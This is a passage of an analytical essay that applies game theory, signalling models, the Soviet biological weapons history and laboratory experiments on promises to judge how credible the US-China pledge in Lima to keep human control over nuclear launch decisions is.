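Let *m* be the strength of a state's human control over its weapons, from 0 (a machine could launch alone) to 1 (people are firmly in charge). The state knows *m*, while its rival considers every value equally likely. After hearing the state's message, the rival decides how far to relax its own forces, a choice *y* that also runs from 0 to 1. Each side wants to make its loss as small as possible:

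- rival's loss = (*y* − *m*)²
- state's loss = (*y* − *m* − *b*)²

The rival wants to relax exactly as much as the state's controls justify. The state wants the rival to relax by an extra amount *b*, called the bias. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) illustrate the bias with a manager who reports to shareholders. Both want to invest more when the firm's prospects are better, but the manager likes running a bigger company and so always wants to invest somewhat more than the shareholders do.

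Between nuclear powers, bias is how much more a state wants its rival to relax than the rival would think wise if it knew the truth. Even bitter enemies can have a small bias on this subject if both fear an accident, because a state with unreliable launch software has good reason to want its rival to be careful around it. Bias is large when a state would benefit from its rival's complacency, for instance because it expects a crisis in which launching faster would give it an advantage.

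Exact reports cannot stay credible if the state has any bias. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the rival takes every figure at face value. A state at 0.5 will claim 0.6. The rival will learn to subtract 0.1, and the state will start adding more. But broad categories can stay credible, because a state that wants to exaggerate slightly has to claim the next category, and the rival may then react more strongly than the state wants.

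The rival responds to each category with its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories, the state must be indifferent between the two responses, so the response it would most like has to lie halfway between them. That preferred response is always *b* above the boundary, which forces each category to be 4*b* wider than the one below it. If the lowest category has width *w*, then *N* categories fill the whole range when

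*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *w* must be greater than zero, *N* categories are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is below 1. Two categories therefore require *b* to be below 1/4. If the bias is 1/4 or more, the state's statements can't give its rival any information.

With a bias of 0.1, two categories give 0.4, which is below 1, but three give 1.2, which is above it. The state can therefore send two messages, "weak" and "strong". The equation becomes 2*w* + 0.4 = 1, so *w* is 0.3 and the split comes at 0.3. The rival responds to "weak" with 0.15 and to "strong" with 0.65. A state at 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each of these. A state at 0.2 would like 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it does better by admitting that its controls are weak.

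| Bias | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Rival's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |

At a bias of 0.1, a free message removes nearly two thirds of the rival's average error, and the state gains as well. Wolitzky notes that both sides prefer the more informative equilibrium in this version of the model.

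The rival responds much less to good news than to bad news. Without any message it would choose 0.5, so "strong" raises its choice by 0.15 and "weak" lowers it by 0.35. "Strong" also covers everything from a state barely above 0.3 to one with perfect controls. Similarly, a government with mediocre safeguards could affirm human control in the Lima sentence without lying. Critics treat this vagueness as a defect, and it is one for anyone who wants to check compliance. In the model, however, a biased speaker can only be believed when it is vague, so a more exact claim would have been less credible.

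Nobody can measure the bias between Washington and Beijing, so 0.1 is only an illustration. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof, but they confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof. A bigger difficulty is that the babbling equilibrium, in which nobody listens, always exists, and the model alone doesn't determine whether two governments will settle on that or on the informative one. Sobel and Crawford argued informally for the informative one. Wolitzky describes later work that supports them under extra conditions, one of which is that the state with the worst controls would not gain by admitting how bad they are. Babbling fails this condition at a bias of 0.1. The worst state wants a response of 0.1 but gets 0.5 if nobody listens, so it would rather admit the truth and get 0, which is closer to what it wants.

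The model also assumes that there is only one thing to talk about. Wolitzky gives an example, from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller who has two goods and cares only about making a sale. A buyer learns nothing if the seller praises both goods. But the seller can credibly say which is better, because it earns the same from either, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Such comparisons may be the most useful part of diplomatic wording. China's acceptance of the narrower Lima wording suggests it was more willing to commit itself on the decision to use nuclear weapons than on the steps around it, whatever it hoped Washington would think of it overall. The result for the seller is fragile, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods would give it a reason to lie.

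### Paying to be believed

A message can also inform because it exposes the sender to a loss. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished leaders who tie their hands, so that they will suffer a loss later if they back down, from leaders who sink costs, taking the loss at once. Mobilising troops is his example of a sunk cost, because the government has spent the money whatever happens next. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a government that cared little about the dispute wouldn't find the loss worthwhile.

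This depends on the honest state gaining more from being believed than the dishonest one. Suppose, in invented units, that being believed is worth 10 to a keeper and 4 to an automator. A signal that requires giving up 6 will then separate them, because only the keeper gains by sending it. The assumption is reasonable for threats, since a state that badly wants a piece of territory gains more from winning it than an indifferent state does. It is much less safe for reassurance. Both a keeper and an automator benefit from a calmer rival, but the automator also gets time to finish its system while the rival is less watchful. If that makes being believed worth 12 to the automator, it would give up as much as any keeper would to send the signal.

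To reassure others, then, a state has to do something that would mainly hurt a deceiver. Destroying a weapon is a good example, because a state with no use for the weapon gives up little, while a state counting on it gives up a lot. The burdens of money, time and diplomatic trouble don't fall mainly on deceivers.

Real signals are also more complicated than the pure cases. Slantchev (2005) pointed out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilisation both sinks costs and makes victory more likely if war comes. Bluffing becomes possible again once a model includes both effects.

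Sullivan's account suggests two burdens China may have accepted in agreeing to the Lima sentence, more than a year of negotiation and some distance from Moscow. The negotiation hardly counts, because a year of diplomats' time is trivial for a nuclear power, and the burden is the same whether a government plans to keep humans in control of nuclear launches or to automate them. The delay might mean that Beijing took the words seriously, since a government that thought they were empty could have agreed at once. It might also mean that Beijing was holding out for a concession, or that it was reluctant to give up the option of automating, as one would expect of a government that planned to do so.

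Distance from Russia is a better candidate, because the relationship matters to Beijing. But even if Sullivan is right, China would have faced the same friction with Moscow whether or not it planned to automate its forces. The gesture is therefore evidence that Beijing wanted this understanding with Washington, but it is little evidence about Chinese launch systems.

### Private talk and a reputation for honesty

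Three political scientists have tried to explain why governments put so much effort into private conversations in which they neither sink costs nor face a public audience.

Anne Sartori, in *The Might of the Pen* (2002), argued that concern for reputation keeps states mostly honest. A state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed next time, so it bluffs sparingly. Shuhei Kurizaki, in *Efficient Secrecy* (2007), argued that a private threat can work as well as a public one because the other side can back down without humiliation. Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), argued that threats are informative because they are risky to make. The listener may decide that relations have broken down and start arming or looking for allies, so a government won't threaten over something it hardly cares about.

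Kurizaki and Trager were writing mainly about threats, and only part of their reasoning applies to promises of restraint. Kurizaki's argument may help explain how China could accept from one president a principle it had rejected at a conference. The risk Trager describes is mostly absent, since no one arms in response to a reassurance, although a third country such as Russia might take offence. Sartori's argument applies best, because a government caught lying about human control will have trouble reassuring anyone about anything else.

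Making a private understanding public does not necessarily weaken it. In *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, Goltsman and Pavlov (2008) extended the Sobel and Crawford model to several listeners and found that a speaker who can inform two listeners separately in private can also inform them with a public message.

The main objection to Sartori's account is that a reputation suffers only if the lie is discovered. Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, discuss treaties under which governments report on themselves. These reports help states show that they intend to comply, but the fear of false reporting limits their use. States often monitor one another as well, and Koremenos and Raustiala's examples include satellites that track whaling ships and instruments that detect the tremors of underground nuclear tests. Launch software produces no tremors to detect,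 so if a government automated its command system in secret, its rivals might not find out for decades. Officials who expect to have retired by then have little reason to worry about their country's reputation.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons are almost as easy to hide as software. On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon's administration unexpectedly announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain had already abandoned its own programme and proposed a treaty to ban the weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such weapons, but has no system of on-site inspection.

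When governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, it restated existing policy for the United States. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities that had made them. The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of its country's programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed.

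The Soviet programme eventually included 40 to 50 research, development and production sites and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of its plants were ready for wartime production, and together they could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. The whole programme was illegal from March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

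A state without biological weapons had no reason to refuse the Biological Weapons Convention, and a state with a secret programme had an even better reason to sign, since refusing would have attracted attention and there would be no inspections. Because both kinds of state would sign, Bayes' rule implies that the Soviet signature should not have changed a careful observer's estimate of how likely the Soviet Union was to have a secret programme.

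Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains why Moscow preferred to hide the weapons. Openly held weapons can deter an enemy, but Soviet planners gave that up for the chance of a technological surprise, with weapons that their enemies didn't know about and couldn't defend against. Zilinskas also repeats a remark attributed to Leonid Brezhnev in 1971, that the Soviet Union needed Western credits and technology for a time while it continued its military programmes. A government in that position gains a lot from being believed, and in the model's terms its bias was far above a quarter. Automated retaliation differs in that much of its value depends on the enemy knowing about it. An automated system for launching first would be more like the Soviet germ weapons.

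Older evidence was more informative than the signature. In 1928 the Soviet Union joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first, and went on developing them. This was legal, but it showed how narrowly Moscow could read a promise. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief Kliment Voroshilov announced that if enemies used biological weapons, his country was "fully prepared" to do the same. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin regarded the remark as a gross indiscretion. It was good evidence because Voroshilov had admitted something his government wanted to conceal.

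In theory, Nixon's signal should have been credible. Destroying stocks would have been a real sacrifice for a country that planned to use them, and American and foreign reporters watched the disposal. But it failed to convince the Soviet officials who mattered most. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and he complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told weapons scientists that the United States was still making germ weapons and that they must do the same. Zilinskas thinks that intelligence chiefs knew better but didn't pass the information on because an American threat helped secure money for Soviet weapons.

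American agencies had also undermined their own government's signal. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After November 1969 a double agent still reported that a secret American programme continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. It gave Soviet officials who distrusted Nixon an American source to cite, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and read Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision.

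The cheap-talk model assumes that the speaker knows the truth, which may not have been so in this case. Very few Soviet civilian officials had clearance for the biological programme, so a diplomat could have vouched for his country in good faith. Leitenberg writes that Soviet officers habitually lied even to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. The same problem could arise in any talks that defence ministries do not attend, such as those on AI in Geneva, because a foreign ministry can pass on only what the military has told it.

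### What false reassurance cost

A worthless signal does harm only when the listener overrates it. In the earlier example, a planner who thinks that automators sign only half the time will put the danger at about 5 per cent after a signature. If automators in fact always sign, the danger is still 10 per cent. A government that plans its defences on the lower figure is worse off than if the rival had never signed.

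Something like this happened after 1972. Zilinskas writes that Moscow could appear to comply with the treaty by keeping its programme secret. He judges that every NATO country would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the agents Soviet laboratories were developing. Few people understood how badly the treaty lacked means of verification and enforcement until the programme came to light between 1989 and 1992.

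It is hard to say how much of this the signature caused. The United States gave up its own weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty didn't trick it into disarming. NATO might have neglected its defences anyway, since secrecy would have hidden the programme even without a Soviet signature. The signature probably did less damage than the secrecy, but it gave Western governments a reason to stop looking.

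The British and American governments learned the truth mainly from people. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. The two governments asked Moscow to end the programme the following March, and their leaders and diplomats raised it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, though Politburo documents show he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, under American pressure, and promised to shut it down.

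More defectors then reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992 the United States and Britain obtained a joint statement in which Russia agreed to let them into its military biological sites. That promise was far more informative than the convention, because outsiders could see whether Russia kept it. Russian negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and the US government's annual reports continued to question whether Russia was complying.

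## How a shared sentence coordinates expectations

A promise can be useful even when the listener learns nothing new about the speaker. Two governments may both prefer to keep to a limit, yet each may abandon it for fear that the other is about to. To avoid this, each needs to know where the limit lies and be fairly confident that its rival has the same limit in mind.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people find a common point without discussing it. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes puzzles he tried on friends and students. In one, they had to meet somebody in New York City on a given day, with no agreed place or hour and no way to communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and its members lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose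 trains arrive at that station.

Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that people settle on because each expects the others to. The station worked because it was conspicuous and unique. Focal points can work even when the players' interests differ. In another puzzle, two players won money only if both named the same side of a coin. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 A players chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 B players, who accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to choose heads.

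### "No gas" and "some gas"

Schelling used the same reasoning to explain how enemies limit a war. The European armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against one another, and he asked whether they could have kept to a different rule, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been fairer to one side, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind, and a first failure might have ended the chance of any limit at all. The two sides could arrive at "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" would have left open how much, where and when. He concluded that unspoken limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, because when they differ only in degree, neither side can tell which limit the other expects.

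He made the same argument about nuclear weapons, at a time when some strategists described small ones as a form of artillery. He replied that their effects may overlap with those of ordinary explosives, but both sides expected armies to treat them differently, and that shared expectation gave the limit its authority. A programme of moving earth with nuclear explosives would erode that expectation, while a test ban, or even long discussion of one, would probably strengthen it. This comes close to the defenders' case for pledges that restate existing policy, since talking about an existing limit can make each side surer of it.

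In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling argues that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war, did not by itself explain why armies refrained from using them. The protocol gave them an agreement they could keep if they chose, and the threat of retaliation with gas gave them a reason to keep it.

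A pledge of human control over nuclear use has the same advantage as "no gas". Either a person decides or a machine does, so governments don't have to negotiate a threshold. If they let machines decide in some circumstances, they would have to agree on which warnings justified it and how little time had to be left.

Schelling also explains why it helps to state a rule before anyone needs it. Suppose two people are on a plane, and one remarks idly that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. The other may think this stupid, but if the plane fails and they parachute out separately, he will remember the remark, know that the first man expects him to remember it, and climb the hill. A sentence agreed at a summit might work the same way in a crisis that left no time for talks. Only one man speaks in the story, though, so it doesn't require a joint statement.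 By this reasoning, Washington had already stated the rule by 2022, and China's agreement in Lima made it more likely that both countries would follow it.

The comparison with gas is weaker when a government breaks the rule. Schelling thought that breaching a stable limit should be "an overt and dramatic act", and soldiers notice a gas attack. A government that rewrote its launch software would give no such sign, and its rival could not respond to a change it hadn't seen. The process that leads to a launch also has no natural break. Officers detect an object, judge what it is, prepare options and pass on an order, and software could gradually take over each step. The closest counterpart to "no gas" would be a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command, which neither president proposed in Lima.

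### A promise that a defector would also make

With a conspicuous limit, each side knows what to expect if the other wants to cooperate, but each still has to decide whether to rely on it. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann devised an example in which a promise seems not to help. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, retell it with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. Each can hunt stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is what Artemis gets.

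| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If both expect stag, neither wants to switch, and the same is true if both expect rabbits. Let *p* be the probability, in Artemis's estimate, that Calliope will hunt stag. Her expected results are:

- stag: 9*p*
- rabbits: 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 + *p*

Artemis does better hunting stag when 9*p* is greater than 7 + *p*, so *p*, the probability that Calliope cooperates, must be above 7/8. The threshold is high because hunting stag instead of rabbits gains her only 1 if Calliope cooperates and loses her 7 if Calliope doesn't. A player who is 80 per cent sure of her partner should therefore hunt rabbits, although both would do better if they both hunted stag.

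Aumann concluded that Calliope learns nothing if Artemis promises beforehand to hunt stag. Even if Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to go after the stag, because Artemis then has the rabbits to herself and gets 8 instead of 7. She will therefore make the promise whether or not she means it.

Farrell and Rabin distinguish two properties of a message about intentions. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what she said once she thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If someone only wants to eat with a friend, her message telling him which restaurant she is going to has both properties. Artemis's promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is neither, since the speaker does better by cheating regardless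 of what the listener believes.

A pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is more like Artemis's promise than the restaurant message. Nearly every government would prefer its rivals to keep people in charge, whatever it plans for its own forces, so a government that meant to automate would usually make the promise anyway to get one in return. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of Aumann's argument, but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring the hunters together.

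### Promises in the laboratory

Economists have tested this with people playing for small sums. In 1992 Russell Cooper and three colleagues published results from a game in which two players who both cooperated earned 1,000 points each, while a player who cooperated alone earned nothing. The safe choice earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to choose it had no reason to lie. Without messages, no pair reached the best outcome in the last 11 of 22 rounds. When one player could announce an intention, 53 per cent of pairs reached it, and when both could, 90 per cent did, according to *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000).

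Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, the working paper for a 2001 article, compared that game with one of Aumann's type. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds with a new partner each time and earned £8.20 on average. In the second game, a player who chose the safe option got 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not. This raises the confidence needed to cooperate from 80 per cent to 7/8, the same as in the hunters' game.

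Without messages, people played Cooper's game and the Aumann-type game almost identically, and mostly chose the safe option. With messages, most players in both games promised to cooperate, but those in Cooper's game kept their promises far more often. Pairs in Cooper's game agreed on the best outcome 148 times and reached it 137 times, while pairs in the Aumann-type game agreed on it 130 times and reached it only 32 times. Messages also raised the share of mismatched rounds in the Aumann-type game from 27 to 47 per cent, and a mismatch leaves the player who trusted the promise with nothing. Based on the reported figures, messages raised average earnings in Cooper's game from about 684 to 886 points a round, but lowered them in the Aumann-type game from about 649 to 638.

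These results supported Aumann, but Charness found the opposite in Barcelona with 252 people, almost all undergraduates. In each pair, one player completed a slip of paper that read "I intend to play" by marking A or B, and then both players chose. Charness used three sets of payoffs, under which a player should cooperate only if at least 2/3, 6/7 or 7/8 confident that the other will (the paper gives 5/6 for the second, but its payoffs imply 6/7). In 95 per cent of cases the sender promised to cooperate, and after such a promise both players cooperated in 282 of 315 cases. The choice of payoffs made no appreciable difference.

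Charness also checked whether senders felt bound by what they had written. In a prisoner's dilemma played under the same rules, senders promised to cooperate 71 times and kept the promise only seven times. In another version, senders chose their move before writing the message. They still promised cooperation 82 per cent of the time, but results varied across the six groups. Two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped, and two were still mixed after ten rounds.

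The table shows how often both players cooperated.

| Experiment | Could a false promise pay? | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, one player promises | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues, both promise | No | 0% | 90% |
| Manchester, Cooper's payoffs, both promise | No | 2% | 70% |
| Manchester, Aumann's type of game, both promise | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Barcelona, Aumann's type of game, one promises | Yes | 16% | 86% |
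| Barcelona, same type, move chosen before the promise | Yes | 13% | 38% |
| Barcelona, prisoner's dilemma, one promises | Yes | not tested | 2% |

The payoffs don't explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona. When Charness used the Manchester payoffs with one promise per pair, both players cooperated in 101 of 120 cases. Two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one, although Cooper and colleagues found that two worked better. Charness also suggests that people may trust a handwritten slip more than an on-screen message, or that students in the two cities expected different things of one another, but doesn't choose between these explanations.

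Clark and colleagues added a third game, in which a player who chose the safe option wanted the partner to choose it too. Nobody had a reason to lie, yet about half the messages announced the safe option, and most pairs ended up choosing it. Honest talk can settle expectations on the worse of two outcomes, as it might if two governments candidly told each other they were preparing to automate.

The experiments refute the general claim that a promise has no effect if a liar would also make it. They show, too, that the effect can almost vanish when cheating pays better whatever the other side does. They can't show how large the effect would be between states, since it differed so much even between two groups of students with the same payoffs. The students knew the payoffs exactly, found out after each round what their partner had done, and lost less than a pound when someone let them down.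 A government does not know how its rival values automation, may never find out what the rival has built, and could lose its cities. States have reputations and can talk for months, which may make their promises more dependable than those of anonymous students, but the president who signs may have left office by the time the state has to keep the promise.

When a state pledges to continue an existing policy, it has already made its choice, as in the version of the Barcelona experiment where messages worked less well. Charness suspects that this order draws the listener's attention to the speaker's interest in being believed. For conduct in later years, however, the promise comes before the choice, as in the version where messages worked best. On this evidence, such a pledge should do more to influence what each side expects when it considers a new launch system than to persuade a rival about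 today's systems.

### Coordination problem or prisoner's dilemma

How far this applies to nuclear weapons depends on what a government would gain by automating alone. If the hunters' payoffs describe two nuclear powers, "stag" means that people keep control of launch decisions and "rabbits" means that a machine takes over. A state that automates alone gets 8, less than the 9 it would get if both kept people in control, so it prefers restraint if it expects its rival to show restraint too. If automating alone were worth 10, perhaps because it allowed a successful first strike, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better to automate even if it were sure its rival would not.

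The danger of an accident works in the other direction. Suppose faulty software lowers both of the automating state's payoffs by an amount *k*, so that it gets 8 − *k* if its rival keeps people in control and 7 − *k* if its rival automates too. Restraint is then better when

*p* > (7 − *k*) ÷ 8

If *k* is 7 or more, a state should keep people in control even if it is certain that its rival won't, so the pledge is unnecessary, as critics say. The state needs to be 50 per cent confident that its rival will keep people in control if *k* is 3, 75 per cent if *k* is 1, and 87.5 per cent if *k* is 0. The required confidence therefore rises as the software gets safer. A pledge can change a decision only when it lifts a rival's confidence past the required level. For example, a pledge that raises a rival's confidence from 70 to 80 per cent matters when *k* is 1, but makes no difference when *k* is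 3 or 0.

These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the two governments knows the real ones. Still, if Sullivan was right that there was no imminent risk, a launch without human control probably frightens both governments enough for restraint to be the better choice on its own. The surrounding systems look more like a prisoner's dilemma. Faster warning and better analysis can help a state whatever its rival does, and the danger they create is harder to see because a person still gives the order. If this is right, the Lima sentence covers the part of nuclear command where the two governments' interests already coincide and leaves out the parts they would be most tempted to automate.

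The temptation to automate may also spread from one state to another. If a rival's machines can spot and assess an attack within seconds, a state whose officers need ten minutes may feel it has to shorten its own procedure. Each step could be reasonable on its own, and neither state would have to break the pledge.

### One phrase, several practices

Schelling pointed out that a couple who lose each other in a department store cannot meet at the lost and found if the store has several. The phrase "human control" has a similar problem, because the presidents agreed on the words but governments could apply them to different practices at each stage of a launch.

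In early warning, one government might require officers to look at the original radar data before telling the president about an attack, while another might let software combine the signals and send its conclusion directly to the leader. In targeting, staff might draw up the options and test them with software, or the software might rank the options and leave the leader a few minutes to accept the first. A president who approves the software's recommendation has literally decided to use nuclear weapons.

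Even launch authority, which seems the clearest stage, is ambiguous. A leader might sign an order in peacetime instructing a system to fire if sensors detect nuclear explosions in the capital and all communication with the government stops. A person would have made that decision, perhaps years earlier, but a machine would judge whether the conditions had been met. One government could call this human control and the other an automatic launch.

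Diplomats and scholars have proposed several terms for the role humans should have. Bode (2025), a policy brief on military AI, lists "human oversight" and "human judgement" as variations on "human control", to which many people add the word "meaningful". According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, "meaningful" reflects broad agreement that it is not enough for a person to simply approve a machine's suggestions. The Lima sentence does not include the word.

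Experts from the two countries have known about the problem for years. The Brookings Institution, an American research institute, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the participants decided that each side should write its own glossary to show the other what it meant by its terms.

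In September 2026, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American set of proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and a Chinese set by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Reuters described them in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would forbid AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking nuclear command systems on its own, a hotline for military incidents involving AI, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The definition would stop the two countries from using the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

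The rule on cyberattacks would extend human control to an action that could start a nuclear crisis before anyone had considered a launch. The rule is simple enough to be a focal point, but a government under attack might struggle to tell whether its rival had broken it. Sisson warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might not know whether the rival's leaders had ordered the attack.

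A hotline is meant to help with that, and Schelling also recommended keeping channels open. He wanted each side to settle in advance who would send and receive messages and on whose authority, because even twelve hours of confusion might be too long in a nuclear war. The existing military line between Washington and Beijing is a poor precedent, since Jiang is worried about exchanges that would be over in minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in War on the Rocks that Chinese officials refused American calls during the February 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system will speak to Washington until the leadership has settled on a response, which may take days.

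### The case for leaving the words vague

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, and there is a reasonable argument against pressing for a definition. China had already refused a broader text in Seoul, and if the Americans had insisted on specifying what a warning officer must check, they might well have left Lima without an agreement. To negotiate a precise text, each government would also have to describe how its command system works, which both treat as one of their closest secrets.

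Bargaining can also cancel out the benefits of an agreement. Farrell and Rabin describe two people who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. If each announces a different plan, they are like pedestrians who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. Governments negotiating a definition could get stuck in the same way, since each would probably favour one that permitted its own systems and ruled out some of its rival's. A vague sentence avoids that contest. Crawford and Sobel's model gives another reason for vagueness, which is that a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's can be believed only in broad terms.

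A shared sentence could also lead two governments to think they have agreed when they haven't. An American planner who hears "human control" may take it to mean the standard in the 2022 review, that people are involved in every critical action, and assume that Chinese officers check each warning before it reaches Xi. If they don't, the planner will underestimate the risk of a false alarm in Beijing. A Chinese planner could make the same mistake about American systems. An openly disputed phrase would do less harm, because both planners would know they needed to find out more.

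Whether the vagueness matters depends on what the two sides need to coordinate. The Lima wording is enough if they only want to rule out a machine that launches on its own without any leader ever having authorised it, because every plausible reading forbids that. But it helps very little if they want to know how far to trust each other's warning systems in a crisis.

The two governments might be able to narrow the gap without agreeing on a full definition. Each could say how it would classify a few hypothetical cases, such as an order signed in peacetime or a leader who has two minutes to approve a machine's first choice. Neither would have to reveal whether it has such a system, and any disagreement would show both where they interpret their shared sentence differently.

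## What makes a pledge costly to reverse

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on how to classify every hypothetical case, one of them might still stop wanting to keep people in charge. The pledge would then restrain that government only if breaking it carried a penalty, as it does for a leader who has tied his hands in Fearon's sense. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that scholars often confused tying hands with sinking costs before Fearon separated them. A leader who sinks costs shows a rival what he wants now, while one who ties his hands changes what he will find worthwhile later.

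Fearon counted only the punishment that a leader's own public hands out, the audience cost. Governments can lose in other ways too. Leaving aside the moral condemnation that follows a broken norm, a government will break a pledge when

*G* > *D* + *R* + *T* + *B*

- *G* is what it gains by breaking the pledge instead of keeping it
- *D* is the domestic cost, including lost votes or the anger of powerful insiders
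- *R* is the reputational cost, because other governments trust its next promise less
- *T* is the cost of the rival's retaliation
- *B* is the bureaucratic cost of rewriting orders, budgets and laws over the objections of officials who like them as they are

A pledge that restates existing policy adds to the penalties a government already faces for reversing that policy. The United States had promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, so a president who automated launches would have had to explain the reversal even without the Lima sentence. The pledge's effect depends on how much it adds. Suppose the existing penalties total 95, in some invented unit, and the pledge adds 1. The pledge then changes the decision only if the government's gain from reversing the policy is between 95 and 96. With a smaller gain the government would have kept the policy anyway, and with a larger one it drops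 the policy despite the pledge.

To see how often that happens, suppose the gain could be anything from zero up to some maximum, with every value equally likely.

| Largest possible gain | Chance of reversal, no pledge | Chance of reversal, with pledge | Pledge cuts the chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0% | 0% | nothing |
| 100 | 5% | 4% | one fifth |
| 120 | 20.8% | 20% | one twenty-fifth |
| 200 | 52.5% | 52% | about one hundredth |

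The twenty-year example in the discussion of the critics assumed that a pledge cut the yearly chance of reversal by a fifth. Here a small fixed cost does that only while the temptation to reverse barely exceeds the existing costs. As the temptation grows, the added cost matters less, which supports the critics' version of the example, in which the effect fades. Defenders therefore need evidence that a pledge adds a large cost or one that grows over time.

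Voters, other governments and the rival can punish a reversal only if they know about it, so a government that thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught will count a penalty of 30 as 3. Secrecy doesn't weaken resistance inside the government in this way, because the officials who would have to change the orders know about the reversal from the start. For something as easy to hide as launch software, that resistance may be the only deterrent that applies in full.

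### What voters punish

Most of the evidence concerns voters, and most of that concerns threats. Real crises reveal little about audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty won't make the threat in the first place. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used a survey experiment instead. Americans read about a country that invaded its neighbour. Some were told that the US president had stayed out, and others that he had threatened to intervene and then did nothing. Approval was about 16 percentage points lower for the president who had made the empty threat. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent cited his inconsistency.

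Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined historical crises, including Suez and the Cuban missile crisis, and found little evidence that publics punish leaders for backing down from threats. Voters cared more about the policy than about whether the leader's words matched his deeds. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that didn't want a fight punished its leader for failing to start one. Leaders also avoided clear commitments. They left the time, place and nature of their response open, and when they retreated they could say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind they had warned about, or that some token gesture had carried out the threat.

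Vague wording also protects a leader who breaks a promise. The Lima readouts don't define "human control," so a leader would have plenty of room to argue that he had kept that pledge.

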